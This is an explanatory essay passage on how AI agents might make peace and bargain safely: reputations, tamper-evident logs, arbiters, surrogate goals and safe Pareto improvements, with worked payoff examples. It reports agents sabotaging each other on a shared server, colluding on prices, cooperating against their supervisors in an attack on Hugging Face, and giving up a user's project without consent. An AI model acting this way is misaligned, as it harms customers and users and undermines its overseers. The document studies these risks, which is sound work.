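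Reliable identities would let agents acquire reputations. Reputation deters lying in human markets, but Anthropic observes that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". An owner can copy an agent or give it a new purpose, so a good record is weak evidence of how the next copy will behave. It makes more sense to attach the reputation to the operator, though a cheat can still start again under another name. If cheating gains 100 and a new identity costs 10, the cheat makes 90 each time. A forfeitable deposit of more than 90 would remove the profit, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

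Reputation also requires a record that others can check. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises whose breach others can detect by watching what happens. Courts or concern for reputation can enforce such promises without anyone inspecting the promisor's reasoning. The commitment problem is therefore easier to solve than it was for the programs that had to read each other's code. A shared log could supply the evidence. Each entry would contain a digital fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry would invalidate the later ones, and the platform would keep its own copy.

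Agents that made peace in the server experiment often deleted their malicious code, which was considerate but could have removed evidence that a human investigator needed. Security teams generally contain an attack and preserve the evidence before they repair the damage, and agents could follow the same order. Even a preserved log can be misleading if an attacker has stolen a key, and it may expose business secrets to those who inspect it.

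The remaining norm is to submit disputes to an agreed arbiter. The arbiter can settle disagreements about what is fair and bind the loser if it controls the disputed resource or holds a deposit from each side. When Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, a separate agent arbitrated the narrow question of whether each reported flaw was new and valid. Whose user should control a server is a harder question because it has no technical answer.

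A panel of agents might do worse than a single arbiter. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while individual members held the facts that should have decided the matter. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running the other models only 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A party with one decisive document could therefore lose if the panel discussed only what all its members already knew. It would be safer to have one arbiter collect all the evidence. The stronger party might still insist on an arbiter that favours it, so the two sides should choose one before they know what they will disagree about.

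### Moving a threat onto something harmless

Even with these norms, some agents will make threats and some will carry them out. A surrogate goal, the safeguard already suggested for commitment races, is an extra goal that redirects threats towards something the agent's owner does not care about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of someone who comes to dread anyone making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A blackmailer could then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening murder.

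*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses a more practical case. Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has instructed his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on those advertisements, so she can threaten to burn the money instead.

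Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and earn Alice $150, and that the advertisements would cost Bob $500. His agent gives in 70 per cent of the time, and Alice carries out her threat whenever it refuses. These figures are invented.

| | Threat to run advertisements | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's average gain | $75 | $75 |
| Bob's average loss | $290 | $140 |

Alice does equally well either way, so she has no reason to object. Bob saves the $150 he would have lost on average when threats were carried out. He still loses $140 to extortion, which a surrogate goal does not prevent, as Baumann says.

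The arrangement works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent really cares about burnt money. If she thinks it is pretending, she will threaten the advertisements instead. Baumann points out that an agent that already has a surrogate goal would rather keep it secret, because publicizing it attracts threats. So it is easier to announce the goal before adopting it, or to build it in from the start.

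The two threats must also cost Alice about the same to carry out. If she could carry out the surrogate threat by burning $20, her average gain would rise to $99 and she would threaten people more often. If it took $300, her gain would fall to $15 and she would return to the advertisements. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann lists uncertainty about how attractive the two threats are as a serious obstacle. He also warns against surrogate goals that make threats less profitable, because a blackmailer might punish people for adopting them by harming what they really care about.

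Even when the costs are equal, Alice may still choose the advertisements. To discourage this, Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats to run them. But if Alice has never heard of the surrogate goal, this will lead her to run the advertisements more often.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal in 101 written scenarios. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. The most reliable method overall used three prompts. The first had the model detect a surrogate threat, the second had it rewrite the threat as an ordinary one, and the third, which contained no mention of surrogate goals, had it decide whether to give in. With this method or with extra training, the models treated the two kinds of threat almost alike. Only explaining the goal in a prompt worked much worse.

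The goal must also not change how the agent behaves when there is no threat. Bob, for example, would not want his agent to campaign against an artist who burns banknotes. In situations that involved burning money but no threat, the three-prompt method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, and extra training changed it by about 9 per cent.

In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to give in to pointless ones. A typical pointless threat was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Almost anyone could extort an agent that gives in to such threats. The experiments measured only how the target responds, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and change its threat.

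### Improving a game without agreeing who would win it

Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. In the game of chicken, ordinary agreements often fail because each side expects the other to yield and so sees any compromise as a loss. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem by making every outcome at least as good for both sides while keeping their incentives the same.

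Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example that could describe two agents competing for a server. Each can press on or yield. The second agent can also concede everything, which is worth 8 to the first agent and 0 to the second. It would normally never do this, because yielding always gives it more. The agents agree that each will secretly write down "press on" or "yield", and they bind themselves in advance to act on the result.

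| What they write | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both press on | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | fight 5 times in 12, otherwise both yield |
| Only the first presses on | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | second concedes; first pays it 3 |
| Only the second presses on | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | second concedes; first pays it 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | second concedes; first pays it 4 |

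The agreement changes every payoff to half its old value plus 2.5, so the same risks are worth taking. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each still presses on one time in six, but its average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. The agreement has to keep some fighting, because if both agents could press on and then share peacefully for 3 each, neither would lose anything by pressing on, and both would always do it.

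The agents must be able to make binding commitments and pay each other. They must also play the new game as they would have played the old one. This last condition is the most doubtful for today's language models. A model might press on more often simply because −2 looks milder than −9, given how much the wording of a game affected the models that Cobben and colleagues tested.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider having the agents sell an outsider a contract that depends on what the agents write down. The outsider would pay them beforehand, and if both agents then pressed on, they could pay the outsider instead of destroying something. With such contracts, safe improvements exist in almost any game where the players' interests are not exactly opposed. However, the outsider would profit from quarrels and might provoke them.

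*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies safe Pareto improvements to programs that can respond to each other's code. If their usual choices would clash, the programs "renegotiate" and switch to an outcome that is better for both. This could get two agents out of a commitment race.

### Peace at somebody else's expense

A deal can be a Pareto improvement for the agents who make it and still harm people outside it. Anthropic's selling agents, for example, avoided a price war by agreeing on minimum prices. Each paid a wholesale price of 10. If competition would have kept the retail price at 11 and they agreed on 14, 1,000 customers buying one item each would pay 3,000 more in total.

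The institutions that support a truce can equally support a cartel. Signed identities show who belongs to it, a shared log shows who has cut prices, and an arbiter can fine them. One possible rule would allow agents to agree to stop damaging each other but forbid agreements on prices, dividing up customers or what to tell their overseers. A platform could enforce part of this by keeping negotiations in channels that auditors can read. That would not have been enough in Anthropic's test, because the sellers did not need a channel to match prices. Competition law mainly targets agreements and is harder to apply to sellers who merely watch each other. Regulators might therefore need to test pricing agents together before companies use them.

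Agents can also cooperate against the people supervising them, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. A norm of courtesy towards other agents should not extend to joining their projects.

Some truces harm the agents' own users. The Go and TypeScript agents that handed over the server program after losing their contest kept a bargain that their users had never approved. A lawyer normally needs the client's consent to settle a case, and the same division of authority could apply to agents and their users. An agent needs no permission to stop sabotaging others, because it had no right to start, but it should get the user's consent before giving up the user's project.

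Users could save time by setting limits in advance. Suppose a user values a program in the chosen language at 100, a working program in another language at 70 and a wrecked server at 0. A contest between three agents with equal chances is worth 80 on average. A fight with the same chances is worth 40 if it wrecks the server half the time. That user would gladly authorise a contest. But if the user's staff can maintain only TypeScript, a program in another language might be worth 10, which would reduce the contest's value to 40. The user would then want to explain the problem to the other two users before anyone ran a contest.

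Waiting for approval also has a drawback, because other agents have little reason to rely on a promise that a user can cancel. Agents should therefore state at the start of a negotiation what they have authority to promise, and the public register could include those limits.

### Who should protect an agent that does not hit back

An agent known never to resist is an easy target unless attackers face penalties. Suppose disabling it is worth 10 to a rival. Without a penalty, the rival always gains by attacking. If the rival's operator must pay 50 whenever someone traces an attack to it, the rival gains only if the chance of being caught is below 20 per cent. Banks rely on the same principle when they tell cashiers to hand over the money and leave the robber to the police.

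Operators can provide much of the protection. If each agent in the server experiment had been able to change only its own files, much of the sabotage would have been impossible. Someone would still have had to choose which version ran on the server, but that was the operator's decision anyway. Operators can help less when the attacker belongs to another company or when an operator has ordered the attack.

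Those cases need a third party, most obviously the platform, which can see both sides, suspend accounts and restore lost work. Companies might file false complaints to get rivals suspended, but requiring a deposit that complainants forfeit for false claims would deal with this. A platform that sells its own agents might also rule in their favour, so companies might need a right of appeal to an outside body. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems sue on their own behalf, but this arrangement works even if only their operators can complain.

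If an attacker can erase an agent's work in two seconds and the platform takes ten minutes to respond, help will come too late, so the agent needs some defences of its own. It could save a copy elsewhere, change its own passwords, refuse messages or disconnect. None of these harms the attacker, so an innocent neighbour would have little reason to retaliate if the agent raised a false alarm. On a shared machine, the operator would have to specify in advance which files and programs belong to which agent.

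Even these defences should not work against people who are entitled to stop the agent. Anthropic wants Claude to comply with a genuine request from the company to pause or stop, and to voice any disagreement rather than undermine the request. It reasons that doing nothing is rarely harmful and that the ability to stop a model is an important safety mechanism. It also warns that people may impersonate the company, so a rival might disable an agent with a forged order. Suppose that obeying a forged order wastes some work, and that resisting a genuine one does 100 times as much harm. If the agent cannot tell them apart, it should obey unless more than about 99 per cent of stop orders are forged. That would make the agent very easy for rivals to stop, so its operator should sign genuine stop orders with a key that rivals do not have.
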